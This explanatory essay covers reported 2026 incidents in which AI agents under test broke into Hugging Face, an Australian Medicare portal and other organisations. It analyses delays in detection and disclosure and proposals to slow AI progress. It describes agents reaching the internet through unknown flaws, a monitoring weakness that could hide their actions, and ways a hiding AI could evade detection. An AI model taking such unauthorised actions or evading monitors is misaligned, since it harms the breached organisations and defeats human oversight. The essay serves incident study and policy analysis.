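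### The AI incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the breach early the following week and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that an AI system was responsible but not which one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

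OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a different set of actions at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach, and the company admitted this publicly on 21 July, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. By OpenAI's timeline, it had shut down the family of models by 23 July and stopped all training of the main model on 25 July. On 18 August it announced a wider two-week pause in some training of its latest models, according to Axios.

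The right explanation came nine days after the attack, which looks fairly quick, but there had been earlier signs. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed by late May that agents were reaching the open internet. On 5 July, staff investigating an outage found unusual activity and opened a security incident. They had a rebuilt system running within five and a half hours but didn't understand the whole problem, and the agents were back on the internet two days later. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

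In the second case, the developer took much longer. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after it began reviewing billions of past runs because of the Hugging Face breach. It told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September. It spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

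Government documents released on 23 November show how the government responded, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the response hour by hour. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and the message arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first looked at it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The portal went offline at six that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

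The portal was closed 88 days after the access, and the government received nothing for the first 83 of them. The agency could have saved two or three days by working through the weekend, but OpenAI could have saved weeks. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. On 6 October, one of its executives told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The company is now reviewing tests back to November 2025, so it may find older incidents with longer delays.

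Anthropic searched its own records after hearing about Hugging Face. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, after finding suspicious transcripts, and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

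The dates for Google are much less certain. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, places a similar incident involving Google's Gemini model in May 2026 but doesn't say when Google found or disclosed it. The article also describes the incident as the first of its kind, which doesn't fit Anthropic's April date.

| Incident | Began | Detected | Disclosed | First action |
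|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face's side | 11 July | week of 13 July (2–5 days) | 16 July (5 days) | by 16 July |
| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's side | 11 July | alert 19 July (8 days), link found 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) | tests stopped from 19 July (8 days) |
| Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | by 12 August (54 days) | government told 10 September (83 days) | portal offline 15 September (88 days) |
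| Anthropic's earliest incident | April | by 24 July (12–16 weeks) | organisations told 27 July, public 30 July | evaluations halted 23 July |

The next table gives the growth that each delay would have allowed in a process that doubled every week, month or year.

| Delay | Length | Weekly doubling | Monthly doubling | Yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July until staff began stopping tests | 5.6 hours | 2% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
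| Start of the Hugging Face breach until the same point | 8.5 days | 2.3-fold | 21% | 2% |
| First noticed internet access, in late May, until the same point | 54 days | 210-fold | 3.4-fold | 11% |
| Anthropic's earliest incident until it halted evaluations | at least 12 weeks | 4,096-fold | 6.8-fold | 17% |
| Access to the Medicare portal until it went offline | 88 days | about 6,000-fold | 7.4-fold | 18% |

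None of these incidents was a takeoff or involved anything that doubled every week. Most of the delay in the Medicare case also came after the harm was over. Services Australia rated that incident low-impact, and people would presumably hurry more if they could see a disaster getting worse. Experience also helps. After Anthropic heard that a competitor's agents had caused an incident, it took about three days to find incidents that had gone unnoticed since April.

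The record also makes detection look easier than it should, because it includes only incidents that somebody eventually found and because the agents left plenty of evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions over roughly two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026). An AI trying to hide could act less often, delete its traces or make its work look like an ordinary task. Detection took up to about 16 weeks even without a determined effort to hide, so a hidden process could run for longer.

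### Which steps a machine could do faster

Noticing is the easiest step to automate. Hugging Face's first warning came from a language model that sorts through security data. The breach took place largely over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a public software registry's own security systems removed a harmful file after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it had not applied them in the tests, so this part of the delay came from a choice about where to use an existing detector.

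AI can speed up attribution too, but it may need evidence from more than one organisation. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first had to find a model that would do the work, because the safety filters of commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysis didn't reveal whose agents were responsible. The connection became clear on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its own evidence and the two companies compared what they had. Software could make such comparisons in seconds if companies agreed to share their evidence automatically, but some of it is confidential.

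A computer can also apply a decision rule almost instantly. OpenAI is developing one whose severity levels determine which behaviour staff must report and what must happen next. It also plans to decide in advance who may pause a system, isolate it or allow it to restart. In late May the company had a signal but no such rule. People still have to choose the threshold, and a sensitive one can produce many false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged one run in a million, a review of a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms. Stopping every flagged run would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, while having a person check each one would bring back the delay.

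The decision to tell others may be harder to automate, because a company risks embarrassment, legal trouble or a false accusation. According to news reports that an Australian official forwarded in September, OpenAI's new timetable was to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. That is much faster than the 29 days it spent checking the Medicare incident. But six business days usually include a weekend, so a process that doubled weekly would still more than double in that time, and it would grow almost fivefold in twelve business days.

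How far a machine can speed up the last step depends on what people have decided to do. A program can stop a test or cancel a password in seconds, but a lockdown depends on millions of people changing their behaviour, and a factory's owners may refuse to close it. Even software can be hard to shut down completely. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. If a copy had been doubling its reach every week, that reach would have grown by about 80% in those six days.

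## Preparing in advance and slowing the takeoff

If a process would move too fast for people to respond, they can make some of their decisions before it starts or try to slow it down. Researchers had proposed both for years, and after the incidents of 2026 the heads of several AI companies also said they favoured slowing down.

### What can wait for better AI, and what can't

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that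 if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

The AI causing the rush could also help people cope with it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. A problem can wait if trustworthy superintelligence will arrive first and people will still have good options when it does. Making AI trustworthy clearly can't wait, because trustworthy superintelligence depends on it. Preparing for new weapons might not be able to wait either, if AI can design them before it is capable enough to defend against them.

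Other problems may arrive only after the chance to solve them has passed. Rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but a country that is already winning has much less reason to agree. The first decisions about the rights of digital beings could set precedents that are hard to undo. Slow institutions also take time to reform, even with good advice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start preparing now. They propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no small group controls advanced AI, and helping responsible, accountable people into the positions with most power over it. They also want developers to build AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice, and governments to remove rules that would needlessly stop officials from using them. Lawyers and diplomats could begin work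 on digital beings and on property claims in space. Finally, decision-makers could learn the subject before a crisis.

Some of these steps would shorten the response delay. A ministry that has already approved an AI system for emergency use doesn't need to spend months buying one. Others take so long that people would have to begin well before a takeoff. A new chip factory takes three to five years to reach mass production, so nobody could spread chip production across more countries during an 18-month takeoff. Preparation works best for problems that people can foresee, but MacAskill and Moorhouse include "unknown unknowns" among their challenges.

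### Rules that act without a new decision

People can also agree in advance on what will make them stop. A company might commit to halting a training run whenever a test shows AI speeding up research beyond a set pace. Most current commitments leave more to judgment. OpenAI promises to slow or stop development when it finds a safety risk unacceptable, but someone still has to decide that the risk is unacceptable while it is growing.

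An automatic rule saves that time but causes false alarms. Suppose a monthly test catches 95% of dangerous accelerations but also raises an alarm in 5% of safe months. If one month in a hundred is dangerous, about five out of six alarms will be false. The rule is still worth having if a justified stop prevents more than about five times the harm that a needless one causes. However, staff who have sat through several needless stops may be tempted to ignore the next one.

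Requiring a second test to confirm an alarm would raise the chance that the alarm was real from 16% to 78%, if the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's. If the second test takes two weeks, a process that doubles every year grows by only 3% in that time, so the delay matters little, but one that doubles every week grows fourfold. The faster the process, the weaker the evidence that has to trigger a rule, and the more false alarms people have to accept.

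### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to back an international project to create the technology and institutions people would need to control how fast AI advances once AI does much of the research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which quotes the letter, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability appears, in one country or worldwide.

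In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

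Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks today's models are strong enough, so an "extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the access of an employee and check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with legal help from their governments. Those governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

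His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for a law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could block the training or use of a model that failed the safety standard for its level of ability. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

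The wait would set a minimum length for each turn of the self-improvement loop. With a 60-day minimum, software efficiency could double weekly through new models only if each model was at least 380 times as efficient as the last. With a 14-day minimum, a fourfold gain would be enough. Companies could still make improvements that don't need a new model, such as better scaffolds. They might also release a series of models that each fell just short of "much more capable", so the effect of the wait would depend heavily on how the law defined those words.

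### What twice as much time would buy

Suppose a takeoff lasts a year and a half at full speed, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and an institution needs six months for each decision. Making one decision at a time, it can make three, or six if pacing stretches the takeoff to three years. Its decisions would also be less out of date when they took effect. If software efficiency doubled ten times during the takeoff (an illustrative number), it would grow tenfold during each decision in the Project's takeoff and about threefold in the slower one.

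However, progress would probably be uneven. In Gan's model, which starts from the same 18-month estimate, AI covers the upper half of its range of ability in the last 2.9 months. An institution that began deciding when AI reached the midpoint of that range would be too late at full speed, and still slightly too late if everything took twice as long. If developers instead spent the extra 18 months on a pause at the midpoint, the institution would have time for three decisions.

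| | Full speed | Half speed throughout | Full speed with an 18-month pause halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| Six-month decisions in total | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Time from halfway to the end | 2.9 months | 5.8 months | 20.9 months |
| Complete decisions in that time | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Halving the speed of a process that doubles every week would help much less. It would still grow 8,192-fold in six months. To limit growth to one doubling per six-month decision, people would have to make the original process 26 times slower.

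### Whether safety research could use the time

A delay also has to produce enough knowledge to make the later models safer. Gan asks when a regulator could promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of delay. He defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control. Under the limit on delay, no stage of development may arrive more than a year late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

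In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and safety research. The risk per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

where F is the AI's level of ability and v is how fast that level is rising. The term h is the danger of running a model at all, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the risk. The great unknown is how much a month of research adds to S.

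In Gan's example, three companies are allowed a combined risk of about 5% a month. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if every chip does safety research, for a total of 17.2 months. The 18-month takeoff plus the permitted year gives them 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can stay within both the permitted risk and the permitted time.

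The policy that Gan examines most closely puts all computing power into safety research for the first year. By the end of that year the laboratory has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of the total instead of half and use the rest for safety. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in Gan's full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months, a loss that Gan values at 13% of five years' service.

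Those figures depend on judgments that nobody has tested. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, while the medians in surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are 5% to 10%. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict government limits on risk would cut the 75% to about 40%. He treats those limits as a one-year pause and calculates that each month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Amodei's view that current models are an excellent source of lessons is a reason to hope for high productivity, but it isn't a numerical estimate.

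Slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's example, extending the takeoff to 30 months by limiting the computing power for capability research then raises that risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer running dangerous models. With safety research at its usual share, an extra month helps most at the start and does harm after about month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains in which new safety knowledge could help. This favours an early pause over the pause at the halfway point, unless stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from weak models stop applying to strong ones.

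Gan also assumes that laboratories obey the rule, that assessors can measure the risk, and that the rival doesn't react. The model is most useful for showing that a regulator needs evidence that safety research has some minimum effect. With that evidence, the regulator could plan around the "extra year or two" instead of only hoping for it.

### Whether slowing down is feasible

Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a single company that stopped for a year would fall behind its competitors, and a country that did the same might lose its whole lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between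 mid-October and 18 November.

One reply is to slow the rival too. Amodei supports restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei implies and leaves room for caution. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone, since the argument about rivals would not apply.

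Neither government welcomed the September proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Export controls give that suspicion some basis, and while they make a slowdown safer for the United States, they also make it less attractive to China. The two governments have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help them notice a danger sooner but doesn't slow AI development.

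Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research itself would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers but do little about a software intelligence explosion, because companies would still be using the models to speed up their own research.

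An agreement also requires some way to catch cheating. Inspectors can detect large amounts of computing power, but Gan notes that they would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. The blogger thezvi thinks a company could easily game the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He adds that companies have given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that nobody would check the regulator, who would have power over the whole industry.

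Delay can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a year's delay in medical research could bring the same loss to other families. Gan's 13% covers only lost services, and he doesn't weigh it against the lives that a lower risk of catastrophe might save. Some critics think slowing down too little would be the greater mistake. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

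Binder's argument that restraint on industrial growth is unstable becomes stronger as growth gets faster. If automated industry doubles every year, a country that breaks an agreement three months before the others gains about 19%. If it doubles every month, the same head start makes that country's industry eight times as large. Agreements would be easiest to keep while growth was still slow enough for countries to catch a violation before it mattered. The argument is weaker against a temporary slowdown in software, which needs to last only until people have finished specific safety work.

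### What companies had adopted by December 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, but didn't disclose the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that some agents reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training.

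In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve security and alignment, but continued smaller experiments. It also began a trial in which a new model that advances the frontier can't help improve later models for 14 days, though it may do safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that this period could get longer. The current 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

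Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. At the start of December, Amodei's speed limit was still an outline for a law, and the ban that Casar and Sanders want was still a bill.
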